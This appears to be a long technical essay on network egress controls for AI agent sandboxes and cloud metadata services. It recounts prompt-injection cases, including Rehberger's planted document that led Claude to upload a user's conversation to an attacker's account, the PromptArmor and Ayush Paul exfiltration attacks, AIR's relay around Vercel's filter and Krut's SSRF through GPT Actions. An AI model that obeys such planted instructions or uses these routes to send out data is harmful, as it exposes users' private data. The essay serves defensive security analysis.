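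Vercel's chief technology officer, who posts as cramforce, has explained why the company rejected two other designs. Filtering only DNS fails because code can connect directly to an IP address. An ordinary web proxy doesn't carry database traffic such as Postgres, and it works only with programs set up to use it. Filtering on the SNI name works for most TLS traffic, whether or not it comes from a web browser.

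Some systems don't use TLS, so Vercel also lets customers approve ranges of IP addresses. Code can then connect directly to any address in an approved range, even if the domain rules forbid it. Vercel says that a policy that approves address ranges but no domains also leaves DNS unrestricted, even if every range is private. So a customer who allowed access only to a private network would have much the same DNS gap that Gebala found in AWS's VPC mode.

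Vercel treats an empty list of approved destinations as a ban on all outbound traffic, including DNS. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in how Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, a program that restricts what other programs can reach, handled an empty list. The program did not properly enforce the network limit when a policy named no allowed domains, so a user who approved nothing could get a weaker barrier than a user who approved one site. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

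### When the proxy becomes the way in

The egress proxy runs outside the sandbox, so it may be able to reach things that the sandbox can't, such as the provider's internal services and the proxy's own metadata service. If hostile code requests an approved name whose owner has pointed it at 169.254.169.254, a proxy that checks only the name will connect to its metadata service and return the response to the sandbox. This is SSRF, with the proxy as the tricked server, and it can expose credentials that the code couldn't reach directly.

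An attacker can do this without taking over a famous website. A wildcard entry approves every name under a domain, and some services let customers create names under the service's domain and choose where those names point. A developer may also approve a small supplier's site without knowing who controls its DNS.

The proxy therefore has to check the address as well as the name. It should refuse private ranges, link-local addresses and addresses that refer to the proxy machine itself, in both IPv4 and IPv6. If a customer needs a private service, the provider can make a narrow exception for it.

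The proxy must also connect to the same address that it checked. If it looks up the name once for the check and again for the connection, the domain's owner can return a harmless public address the first time and an internal one the second, an attack called DNS rebinding. According to Tuttle, Vercel's firewall checks the SNI name against the domain list and the actual destination against the address rules, and a denied range overrides an approved domain.

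Code in the sandbox could also get past a firewall that intercepts connections, because the code chooses the name and the address separately. It could write an approved name in the SNI field but connect to an unapproved server. The firewall therefore has to check that the address belongs to the name. Vercel states that traffic can go only to servers that serve the approved name.

Redirects are dangerous when a proxy, such as a download tool, follows them on the script's behalf. The tool might fetch an approved page that redirects to an internal address. Because the tool makes the next request itself, the sandbox's filter never checks it. The tool has to repeat the name and address checks for every redirect. Otherwise, an attacker can bypass the filter with a single approved site that redirects visitors elsewhere.

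### Settings that connect but don't contain

The environment variable that points programs to a proxy provides connectivity but no containment, because code can unset it, as *Arctic-SWE* notes.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Codex internet access not working*, a user reported that tests contacting an outside service failed with an error saying the network was unreachable. Another user replied that the program had to use the proxy variable. This was irritating for people whose software ignored the variable, and a brief note in the documentation would have helped them. But a secure design should produce this failure. If OpenAI had set the variable without blocking direct connections, a program that ignored it would have had access to the whole internet.

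The block also has to cover every program that hostile code can start. In the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, new processes inherited the restrictions, and the agent couldn't reconfigure the proxy. Copilot's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it and recommends against treating it as a comprehensive security solution.

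### An upload to somebody else's account

Even a filter that identifies every destination correctly can let data out, because an approved service may store files for anyone with an account.

Anthropic's code execution tool for developers has no network access, but the sandbox in the Claude app can reach package managers under the default setting that Anthropic describes for Team and Enterprise customers. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger examined this setting's list of approved destinations. He reports in *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red, that the first entry was api.anthropic.com, the address programs use to access Anthropic's own services.

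One of those services stores files. A program uploads a file using an API key, which works like a password, and the service puts the file in the account that the key belongs to. Rehberger planted instructions in a document and asked Claude to summarise it. Claude followed the instructions, copied the user's most recent conversation into a file, and uploaded it to the attacker's account using the attacker's key.

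Claude often refused to follow the planted instructions, apparently because a visible key looked suspicious, and Rehberger needed several attempts to find a version that worked. These refusals help, but they are a weak substitute for a network limit because an attacker can keep rewriting the document.

Each upload through the Claude route could hold up to 30 MB, and every packet went to a destination that Anthropic had approved. Sending the same amount through DNS would take about 667,000 lookups at the 45 bytes per lookup that BeyondTrust used.

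Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Rehberger disagreed because the default network settings had allowed an attacker to take private data. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such data theft was in scope and said it had wrongly closed the report because of a mistake in its process.

Anthropic had already warned users that Claude could be tricked into sending out information, and advised them to watch it and stop it if it did something unexpected. That is hard to do when an agent is meant to work unattended. The name "package managers only" also gave users little reason to expect that the setting could let files out. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reported that network access was on by default on certain plans, so some users were exposed without having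 turned it on.

Three months later, the security company PromptArmor used the same route, with an attacker's key, to take files from Claude Cowork, another Anthropic assistant with an allowlist (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Anthropic had acknowledged that the problem was a security matter but evidently had not removed it from every product. Claude Code's Trusted list still includes api.anthropic.com. We can't tell from the list whether the service now accepts uploads to a stranger's account, because a check on the account would be separate.

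### Approved names and other destinations

A program can also use domain fronting to reach a site that the developer never approved. It names an approved site in the unencrypted SNI field and a different site inside the encrypted request. The filter approves the connection based on the first name, but a machine that hosts both sites may use the second to choose which one handles the request.

Vercel says its firewall does not prevent domain fronting by default. Many hosting companies reject requests whose outer and inner domain names differ, which reduces the risk. Vercel suggests approving specific domains whose servers don't host other people's sites. The firewall can also decrypt the request and replace the inner name with the approved one.

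In October 2026, the security startup AIR published a different way around Vercel's filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that AIR's researchers had code in the sandbox send a specially made certificate to an approved server. When the server processed the certificate, it contacted a machine the attacker controlled. Data could leave this way even though the sandbox never connected to the attacker's machine.

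In this case, the filter correctly identified the server the sandbox had connected to, but that approved server then made the forbidden connection, so the attack is a form of SSRF against a third party. Tuttle had written in August that a trusted package service could become a relay, so Vercel knew about the general danger before AIR published this example.

AIR's technology chief, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel was unsure how to patch the flaw and had told AIR it needed time to find a fix. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. Its firewall documentation, last updated in September, doesn't mention a fix. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack but couldn't rule it out.

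The public account leaves open questions such as how many commonly approved servers behave this way and how much data one can carry. AIR also sells AI security, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Still, its demonstration shows that a correct list of destinations doesn't determine where data ends up, since each approved server may make its own connections.

### What the repairs cost

Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's Anthropic account. This is probably the best fix for that case. Anthropic runs both the sandbox and the file service, so it can tell whose session is making the request and reject another customer's key. A user who legitimately works with two accounts would lose some convenience, which seems a minor drawback.

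Binding a session to an account is harder with other companies' services, because the filter has to handle each service's way of identifying users. Claude Code already does this for GitHub, where Anthropic sends operations through a separate proxy. The proxy restricts API requests to the projects attached to the session and lets the agent upload changes only to its current branch. This can block legitimate work, such as a setup script downloading a program from an unattached project. Each service also needs its own proxy, which someone has to build and maintain, so the approach makes sense for GitHub and perhaps a few others, but hardly for two hundred entries.

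Instead of allowing access to a public package registry, a provider can offer a read-only mirror. Anyone with an account can publish to a public registry, so hostile code might put stolen data in a package and publish it there. With a mirror, the sandbox can download packages but not publish them. ChatGPT's package proxy seems to be similar. Willison (2026) describes it as using curated internal registries in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*. A mirror doesn't help when code needs live exchange rates or a company's own database. The provider also has to keep the mirror secure, since every sandbox can reach it. A compromised package server was part of the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

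OpenAI's preferred extra precaution is to restrict the methods, or types, of web request. Users can limit Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which programs normally use to read information. This blocks POST, which programs use to submit information, so it would stop an ordinary file upload like Rehberger's. It would also stop many legitimate requests, including some that only read information. Git, for example, normally uses POST even to download a project over the web.

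A GET request can still carry a secret in its web address. With an allowlist, the attacker would need to see the addresses requested from an approved site, which is hard but not impossible. Limits on request methods therefore work best with a short list of sites that don't show their visitors' requests to other customers.

The filter can't read the method of an encrypted request without decrypting it. It must also decrypt traffic to enforce rules about pages or accounts, and to replace the inner name in domain fronting. Decryption might also stop AIR's attack, because a decrypting firewall opens its own connection to the approved server and the certificate from the sandbox would presumably never reach that server. Smalley doesn't report that either company tested this.

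When the filter decrypts traffic, programs that keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities need extra configuration, and services that identify users by certificate may stop working. The provider's filter also handles passwords and private data in readable form, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers. Vercel limits this by decrypting only traffic to domains for which a customer has written special rules.

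On Vercel, a rule that matches certain requests does not block the others. If a customer writes a rule for one page of an approved site, requests for every other page still go through unless the customer adds a final rule that rejects them. A customer who assumes the whole system refuses requests by default could easily leave that rule out.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by cutting off network access once the agent no longer needs it. Codex does this by default when setup ends, and Vercel lets customers change the policy while the sandbox is running. An agent can then fix a bug offline if it needs only the libraries already installed, but it has to start again if it turns out to need another. Setup remains a risk because installing a library often runs its author's code, and on Codex that code has full internet access.

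## Open internet access with nothing valuable inside

An allowlist works best when somebody can name the destinations in advance. Suppose the user with the sales spreadsheet asks which of the company's products are now cheaper from competitors. The assistant has to search for competitors, open their online shops and follow links to sites that neither the user nor the provider has heard of. Most research is like this, and so is testing software that depends on several outside services.

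Supporters of open access also doubt that allowlists stay narrow. OpenAI admits that finding the right domains for Codex may take "some trial and error", and its preset list includes domains as broad as google.com and azure.com. Developers have a reason to add an entry whenever a task fails, but little reason to remove one later. Eykholt and colleagues, who favour strict limits, found a related problem in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with overlapping lists of permitted users, tools and plugins. Its rules were so hard to understand that users might weaken them or make mistakes that an audit would miss.

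A long list of approved domains can also hinder legitimate work without stopping data theft. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, whose browser could visit only approved domains. The default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read whatever is sent to it. The security company PromptArmor showed that a web page with hidden instructions could make the agent collect cloud credentials and send them to an address there.

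The open design is meant to make the sandbox not worth attacking. If it contains no passwords or private files and has no route to internal services, an attacker who takes it over gains a temporary Linux machine with an internet connection. AWS rents similar machines for about nine cents per processor-hour, according to Gebala. In August 2026, Willison wrote that models had become so good at getting through firewalls that he wanted a productive way to run agents without harmful tools or data.

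### Services that start open

Several services gave sandboxed code open internet access in late 2026, either by default or as a setting.

| Service | Starting access | Limits a customer can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's cloud agents | Any external host | An allowlist, with or without Cursor's default domains |
| Mistral's Vibe Code Web | The internet, with rate limits | No allowlist yet |
| Devin | Unrestricted unless a security profile applies | A profile with an allowlist |
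| E2B | The internet | No access, or lists of permitted and blocked destinations |
| AgentCore in Public mode | The internet | Sandbox mode or VPC mode |

Cursor's *Secrets & Network* warns that its agents run every command without asking, so injected text could trick one into uploading code to a malicious website. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* explains that the company's coding agent, Vibe Code Web, needs the internet to install libraries, read documentation and use outside services. Cognition's *Security Profiles* describes network limits as optional for its coding agent, Devin, and Cognition strongly recommends internet access. E2B's *Internet access* covers a more general service on which developers build their own agents.

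AWS calls AgentCore's public network setting "suitable for less sensitive or open-use scenarios", which is close to the open design's condition that the sandbox contain nothing valuable. Google's Jules also ran coding tasks in short-lived virtual machines, but Google is closing it (Hale, 2026, *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*).

### What has to be true of the sandbox

The case for open access holds only if the sandbox contains no credentials or private data, has no route to internal addresses, and is limited in the harm it can do to outsiders.

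The price comparison needs no credentials, so a provider can easily keep anything valuable out of the sandbox. But a coding agent working on a private project usually needs permission to download the code and upload changes. Mistral puts a GitHub token in the sandbox for this, and tells customers to keep production secrets out. Cursor hides what it calls runtime secrets from the model but stores them as environment variables, so a hostile script could presumably read one and send it away. In Gebala's test of Public mode, the code could also use the sandbox's execution role to call AWS. A credential broker can keep some of these secrets outside the sandbox.

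The sandbox stops meeting the condition about private data as soon as the user uploads the spreadsheet. Invented sales figures would be enough to test the script, but they can't answer the user's question. Open access suits research on public sources much better, although the search terms might still reveal, for example, which company the user is thinking of buying.

A sandbox may also keep private data after the session ends. Mistral deletes the sandbox then, but Cursor keeps encrypted copies of the machine's disk until nobody has used them for 90 days, and customers can't delete them on demand. These copies save an agent from repeating its setup, but a hostile program installed in one run could still be there in the next.

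Blocking internal addresses is easier, because the price comparison needs only public sites. *Configure the network egress jail*, the instructions for a small project that runs Claude, describes a filter that blocks private and link-local addresses but leaves the internet and DNS open. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar option for Codex on a developer's own computer, in which a rule can allow every public site while the proxy blocks private addresses and names that resolve to them. OpenAI warns that its check reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of DNS rebinding.

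However, customers sometimes want the sandbox to reach their internal network. Cognition's *VPN Configuration* explains how to connect Devin to a company's network so that it can use private package registries and test servers, and Cursor also supports private connections. An agent with both a private connection and open internet access can read from an internal database and send the contents anywhere.

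### The lethal trifecta

The rule of thumb mentioned earlier about dangerous combinations comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). The trifecta is private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, prompt injection can make it find the private data and send it out.

The price comparison combines all three. The spreadsheet is private, a competitor's page is untrusted, and the script can contact any server. The page might contain hidden instructions for assistants to include the visitor's sales figures in their next request.

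Open internet access always provides a way to send data out, because a script can put data such as a sales total in a web address and request that address from the attacker's site.

A model can leak data just by choosing which links to follow. Willison describes an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude's web-fetching tool, which blocked addresses that the model had made up but allowed links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the links that spelled the user's name. Each choice among 26 letters carries at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, but Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched. Code with open internet access can upload a whole spreadsheet directly.

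A better-trained model might refuse the hidden instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios on coding agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software instead of the user decides whether an action may go ahead. This is an impressive result, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about

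3/720 ≈ 0.4%.

Repeated attempts at one scenario are probably not independent. Counting each scenario once raises the limit to 3/72, or about 4%. Attackers can also invent scenarios unlike those in the test.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation and suggested a case he thought would be hard to stop. A project's instructions could include a command to run a package that supposedly downloads files needed for testing but actually sends out all the data it can find. The command would look like ordinary development work.

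Willison thinks the outbound channel is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound requests that could carry private data. It doesn't stop injected text from affecting an answer. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the loss of functionality was worthwhile mainly for people at higher risk. Supporters of open internet access remove the private data instead. This breaks the trifecta equally well, but it only works for tasks that don't need the data.

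### Two systems that were open but not empty

In May 2026, Eykholt and colleagues published penetration tests of the GitHub assistant and the chatbot platform. Both systems allowed unrestricted outbound connections but failed the open design's other conditions, because they held or could reach valuable things.

The researchers worked on an isolated copy of the GitHub assistant, with access to its code and a diagram of its infrastructure. They considered two attackers: an outsider who could only submit a bug report, and a project owner who could also change the project's code. The assistant acted on a report only after an owner had tagged it, and its developers treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant did next. But the researchers could hide instructions in a report so that the model received them while the owner saw nothing unusual. An outsider could also practise attacks on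 their own projects, because the assistant gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed.

The assistant was supposed to run only approved commands, but some of those commands could start other programs. The researchers used those commands to open a connection to their own server, take direct control of the container and bring in more tools. They could then reach the stored copies of other code repositories. The monitoring system didn't flag any of this because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

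Users of the chatbot platform could write their own tools in Python and run them from a debugging page, so an attacker could run code without persuading a model. The platform had few restrictions because its developers thought of it as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before putting a chatbot into production. Besides the internal addresses and other users' files, the researchers found security certificates and information about the internal system.

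Eykholt and colleagues recommend limiting outbound traffic to explicitly authorised destinations. That would have stopped the connection to their server, but might not have prevented access to the stored repositories, which an assistant may be authorised to use. They don't report whether they repeated the attacks with outbound traffic blocked or how often their injections worked, so the tests don't measure how much a filter would have helped.

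Two systems are also a small sample, and the GitHub assistant used open models from 2025, which were probably easier to trick than today's best models. The researchers had inside information, though they say a determined attacker could have inferred much of it. The tests show how easily a sandbox can come to hold valuable things, since presumably nobody meant to leave one user's files where another could read them, but they don't count against a sandbox that really is empty.

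### Harm to people outside

Removing everything valuable from a sandbox protects the customer but doesn't protect other people on the internet. Open access still gives a malicious user a disposable machine with a good connection. They could use it to scan thousands of computers for weaknesses, send spam or attack a website, and the victims would see the provider's IP address instead of the user's. A model can cause similar harm without a malicious user, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

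The provider therefore has to limit what leaves the sandbox even if nothing inside is secret. Mistral limits the rate of outbound calls. It also blocks connections from the public internet to the sandbox, which makes the sandbox harder to use as a server for fraudulent web pages. A rate limit can make a large scan or spam campaign impractical, but it does much less against an attack that needs only one request.

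Cursor publishes the IP address ranges that its cloud agents use. The owner of a website under attack can look up the source, complain to Cursor and block the range, but the block would also shut out Cursor's honest customers.

Some companies use Cursor's published IP ranges to let its agents through their firewalls. Customers appear to share those addresses, in which case a company that allows the whole range also lets in other customers' agents. Cursor advises against relying on IP addresses as the main security control.

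### Opening the network for part of the job

The price comparison needs the internet and the spreadsheet, but not at the same time. The assistant could collect competitors' prices in a sandbox that has open internet access but no private files. It could then compare them with the spreadsheet in a separate sandbox with no internet access. Hidden text on a competitor's page might still make the answer wrong, but it couldn't send out the sales figures.

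The separation has to cover what the model has read as well as the files themselves. If a model has read the spreadsheet and then searches the web for a missing price, it could include sales figures in the query. The user may have to look up the price themselves or start a new search without the spreadsheet, which is slower but seems worthwhile to keep the figures private.

Some research may not need live pages. By default, Codex's search tool uses results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of visiting each site. This reduces exposure to newly planted text, although OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. The index can't replace live access for tasks such as testing a website.

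Coding agents can follow a similar order by installing packages and closing the network before the private data arrives. A hostile package may remain in the sandbox, but it can't send anything out while the network is closed. If somebody reopens the network, the package can send whatever it has saved, so it is safer to delete the sandbox after the private work. Developers may find this order awkward because a project's own files usually list the packages it needs, but they could load that list first and the rest of the project later.

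Codex's cloud service applies the same idea to secrets, which are available during setup but not once the agent starts. This protects them from the agent, but not from a hostile package that runs during setup. The arrangement can also be inconvenient. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a discussion from the product's research preview, one user said that package downloads failed during tasks because the network had closed. Another needed a GitHub token to download private packages during setup but couldn't get the secret to work.

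With Devin, a user can approve a new destination for one session when the agent asks for it. Cognition lets administrators set a limit that these approvals can't exceed. This preserves some flexibility, but the user has to judge whether an unfamiliar site is safe. If an administrator tightens a profile during an attack, the new rules don't apply to a running session until it next wakes or restarts.

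E2B lets developers change network access while a sandbox is running, so a program can install packages with the network open and then close it. Each update replaces all the earlier rules, so an empty update clears them and would presumably restore the open default, even with private data in the sandbox. If the developer leaves even one domain on the allowlist, E2B also permits traffic to an outside DNS server, which may leave room for DNS tunnelling. While the sandbox holds private data, turning internet access off completely is therefore safer than keeping a short allowlist.

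## What server-side request forgery taught about metadata services

Turning off a sandbox's internet access doesn't necessarily cut it off from the metadata service, because a request to that service doesn't have to leave the machine. When Gebala tested AgentCore's Sandbox mode, code running in it couldn't reach Google but could still get a session token from the metadata service. Cloud providers designed most of the service's protections before AI sandboxes were common, mainly to stop SSRF, in which the attacker can't run code on the machine.

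### Why the credentials are at a fixed address

Suppose a company starts fifty copies of a web server, and each copy has to read files from S3. If the developers write a password into the program, anyone who can read the program has the password, and changing it means updating fifty machines. If they keep the password in a separate vault, each server needs another password to open the vault.

A cloud provider can avoid this problem because it already knows which machine is which. It puts the metadata service at the same local address on every machine, so a newly started program can request credentials there before it has any settings.

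The machine's position on the network therefore takes the place of a password. Amazon's first version, IMDSv1, answered any simple request from the machine. This is safe only if the owner intends every request the machine makes, but many web servers make requests on behalf of strangers. When the picture-fetching website described earlier requests the metadata address, the request looks the same as one from the owner's software.

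The credentials expire, but an attacker who can forge one request can usually forge another and get a new set.

### The Capital One breach

On 17 July 2019, a stranger e-mailed the American bank Capital One to say that some of its data seemed to be on GitHub. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), the bank found a file there dated 21 April. It contained the address of one of the bank's servers, a list of more than 700 storage buckets and three commands, which Capital One tried and found to work. The first command obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role", the second used the role to list the bank's buckets, and the third copied files out of them.

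The complaint attributes the intrusion to a misconfigured firewall that let outside commands reach the server. The firewall was a web application firewall (WAF), a program that filters the requests coming in to a website. KrebsOnSecurity's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) identifies the method as server-side request forgery (SSRF). According to Wiz's *Capital One incident March 2019*, the intruder used the firewall, ModSecurity, to relay requests to the metadata service, which returned the credentials of the firewall's role.

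KrebsOnSecurity reported that that role could list and read all the files in any of the bank's buckets. The firewall doesn't seem to have needed this access, since Capital One told the FBI that the role did not normally list buckets.

The stolen credentials also worked from machines other than the bank's. Capital One's logs showed somebody using the role through Tor and a commercial VPN, which both hide a user's location. The intruder copied nearly 30 gigabytes on 22 March, 117 days before the e-mail.

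Most of the data came from credit card applications. It included names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories, along with about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) put the number of applicants at about 100 million.

The FBI arrested Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer who had written software to search for AWS customers with misconfigured firewalls. The appeals court's opinion, in Justia's *USA v. Thompson* (2025), describes how Thompson scanned millions of addresses, obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30 of them. The opinion doesn't explain the difference between those figures, but it notes that Thompson could download data only if the credentials permitted it, so narrower roles may have protected some of the other organisations. Thompson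 also used stolen credentials to start new servers and mine cryptocurrency at the victims' expense, which shows that stolen credentials can cost a victim money even if they don't give access to any files.

In August 2020, the bank regulator OCC (2020) fined Capital One $80 million for moving important systems to the cloud without an effective way of assessing the risks, and for not correcting the deficiencies in time. A jury convicted Thompson in 2022, and the judge imposed a sentence of time served, roughly 100 days, and five years of probation. In March 2025, the appeals court threw out that sentence as unreasonably light. The same judge then reimposed time served, with five years of supervised release, and kept the $40.7 million restitution order, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*.

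### Whether Amazon was to blame

In a statement to KrebsOnSecurity (2019), Amazon blamed the misconfigured firewall and denied that the metadata service had caused the breach in any way. Two US senators disagreed, and the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC* asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Amazon had broken the law by failing to secure the servers it rented to the bank. The senators wrote that Google had included mandatory protection against SSRF since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*.

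Amazon answered that SSRF was only one of many steps and that the intruder could have used other methods, according to PubKGroup's *Senators Push for FTC Probe into Amazon over Capital One*. A properly configured firewall or a narrower role would have prevented the theft, even with IMDSv1. But Thompson found credentials to take at 200 or more organisations, which suggests the mistake was easy to make. Amazon could protect all those customers at once by changing the metadata service, while each customer could fix only its own firewall.

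Amazon did change the service. In November 2019 it released IMDSv2, although AWS still called the old version "fully secure" in the announcement.

### How IMDSv2 and its rivals work

Besides its method and address, a web request has headers, which are labelled lines of extra information. IMDSv1 needed only a GET request to the right address. With IMDSv2, a program first sends a request using PUT, a method normally meant for storing something. A header in that request sets how long the session should last, up to six hours. The service returns a secret session token, which the program must include in a header of every later request.

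The PUT request is mainly meant to stop attacks through open firewalls. Web application firewalls usually pass on a visitor's headers unchanged, but AWS found that the vast majority of the third-party products it examined don't allow PUT. Someone who can make a server fetch a link can't normally turn that fetch into a PUT request, or copy the token from the first reply into a second request.

IMDSv2 also refuses to issue a token if the request has an X-Forwarded-For header. Reverse proxies, which receive requests from the internet and pass them to machines behind them, normally add this header to record who sent the original request. Its presence therefore suggests that the request came from outside the instance.

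The last protection is a hop limit. Every packet on a network carries a counter, and each machine that forwards the packet subtracts one and discards it if the counter reaches zero. A typical packet starts at 64. The packet containing the session token starts at 1, so it can reach a program on the same machine but not a program one hop further away:

1 − 0 = 1 (delivered), 1 − 1 = 0 (discarded).

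A program uses the session token to get cloud credentials. The token works only on the machine where the session began, but the credentials may work from anywhere, as they did for Thompson.

Google Cloud and Azure instead require a special header on each request, as Assure IT's *AWS Metadata Endpoint* explains. The header isn't secret, but it stops an attacker who can supply only a link and so can't add headers. Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* describes setting a header through SSRF as unlikely, but AWS found many real flaws that allowed it and argued that its token was always more effective than a fixed header. AWS was comparing its own product with its competitors', but its reasoning is sound, since getting a token takes more steps than copying a published header.

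This also weakens the senators' comparison. If Capital One's firewall passed on visitors' headers unchanged, as such firewalls usually do, Thompson could have added a fixed header to the forged request, so the protection that Google and Microsoft already had might not have stopped this attack.

Containers that share one virtual machine may need different roles, so they get credentials differently. Amazon's container service provides them at a second local address, 169.254.170.2, and an environment variable in each container holds that container's path at the address. Amazon's service for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, can use another local address and a token stored in a file. An attacker who controls only the link a server fetches would have to guess the path or the token, but code in the container can read them.

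### A slow change of version

AWS left both versions on in 2019 because turning off IMDSv1 would have broken customers' older software. It gave customers a count of the requests each machine still made to IMDSv1, so they could see when it was safe to turn that version off. It also began marking credentials with the version that had issued them. A customer can use the mark to make a storage bucket refuse credentials from IMDSv1.

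The move to IMDSv2 took years. SANS, a security training organisation, said that most ready-made machine images in AWS's marketplace still ran IMDSv1 by default, although Amazon Linux 2023 was moving to IMDSv2. In 2023, AWS announced that new types of virtual machine would support only IMDSv2, but InfoQ (2023) noted that customers could still enable IMDSv1 during the transition.

### Three attackers and five defences

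How well these defences work depends on how much of the request the attacker controls. The table compares an attacker who can supply only a URL, one who can also choose the method and headers, and one who can run code in a sandbox.

| Attacker controls | Session token | Required header | Hop limit | Firewall outside the sandbox | No role attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a URL | Stops the attack | Stops the attack | Helps only across an extra hop | Stops the attack if it covers the machine making the request | No credentials to steal |
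| URL, method and headers | Fails if the attacker can read the reply and send a second request | Fails | Helps only across an extra hop | Stops the attack if it covers the machine making the request | No credentials to steal |
| Code in the sandbox | Fails | Fails | Helps only across an extra hop | Stops the attack if it blocks every metadata address | No credentials to steal |

The token and the header work only if the attacker cannot write a proper request. A program in the sandbox can send a PUT request, read the reply and add any header, as legitimate software does. BeyondTrust points out that anything running in an AgentCore microVM can obtain a token and read the role's credentials.

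The hop limit is the only part of IMDSv2 that can stop hostile code, and it works only in some network setups. Suppose a provider runs customers' containers on an Amazon virtual machine, and each container has its own network behind that machine. The token needs one extra hop to reach the container, so the machine discards it. This protects the provider's role, which may be much more powerful than anything the customer has. If the container shares the machine's network, there is no extra hop and the token reaches the container.

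The hop limit also applies only to the reply that contains the token. If IMDSv1 is still on, the code doesn't need a token. If an operator raises the limit to 2 so that one container can use the metadata service, the token can reach every other container one hop away.

A firewall outside the sandbox blocks a request to the metadata service even if the code forms it correctly, provided the operator puts the firewall on the request's path. Firecracker answers requests to its own metadata service, MMDS, before they reach the tap device, so a filter after that point can't block them. A provider that uses Firecracker therefore has to turn MMDS off or keep credentials out of it.

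If the sandbox has no role, the metadata service has no role credentials to expose, but it may still expose other information. Unit 42 used the log-upload address in AgentCore's metadata to send a deliberately faulty request to S3, and the error message led the researchers to the number of an internal AWS account. This was much less serious than losing a role's credentials. AWS replied that the behavior was expected and that the address allowed uploads only to one specific place.

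### The missing token in AgentCore

AgentCore became generally available in October 2025, almost six years after AWS released IMDSv2. A month later, Unit 42 reported that AgentCore's metadata service answered simple requests that had no token, as IMDSv1 had done.

The researchers found this while running code in Code Interpreter, where it saved hostile code only one step. They considered it more serious in AgentCore Runtime, which hosts the agent's own program and where customers' users aren't supposed to run arbitrary code. If an agent there had a tool that fetched web pages without checking the address, an outsider could have used it to request the role's credentials, and the lack of a token requirement would have made this much easier. Unit 42 called it a "critical security regression".

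On 14 February 2026, AWS made MMDSv2, which requires a token, the default for newly created agents. It also turned off the old version in new tools for accounts that had never used Runtime, Code Interpreter or AgentCore's browser tool. Agents created before that date could keep the old version, but AWS gave customers a way to disable it. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* recommends checking that every runtime requires the token.

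The browser and Code Interpreter tools apparently still accepted both versions for existing customers. In April, Gebala's sandbox refused a request without a token, which would fit an account that had not used AgentCore before the change.

### A forged request from ChatGPT

An assistant can also make requests from outside its sandbox. Custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks, can connect to other services, such as a weather service, through a feature called Actions. The user setting up the GPT enters the service's web address and login details, and OpenAI's servers make the request.

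In 2025 the security engineer Jacob Krut found that OpenAI's servers didn't properly check these addresses. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* describes how Krut used Actions to reach Azure's metadata service and obtain an access token for the Azure identity that OpenAI's servers used.

*ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025) describes how the attack failed twice before it worked. Actions accepted only HTTPS addresses, and Azure's metadata service uses unencrypted HTTP. Krut got around this by entering an HTTPS address that redirected OpenAI's servers to the metadata service. Azure then refused the request because it lacked a required header. But Actions let users choose the name and value of a header for their login details, and Krut used that setting to add the missing header.

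Azure's required header blocked Krut while he controlled only the address, but not once he could also set a header, which is the weakness AWS had described in 2019. IMDSv2's token would have been harder to get, since Krut would have had to send a PUT request and then include the token it returned in a second request. Some assistants give users enough control to do even that. The Actions feature in LibreChat, an open-source program similar to ChatGPT, supported various methods and custom headers, and by default did not limit which services it could contact, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-69222* (2026). That entry concerns version 0.8.1-rc2, which had fixed an earlier SSRF flaw that let users reach cloud metadata services, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-66201* (2025).

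OpenAI rated Krut's finding as high severity and quickly fixed it. The token was for Azure's management interface, so an attacker might have used it to explore or change OpenAI's cloud systems. The published accounts don't list the identity's permissions or report that Krut used them, so it's hard to judge how much damage was possible.

Code isolation would not have prevented this, because Krut didn't run anything in ChatGPT's Python sandbox, and a firewall around that sandbox would not have covered the servers that handled Actions. A provider that has blocked network access from its sandbox still has to check every other feature that fetches a URL for a user.

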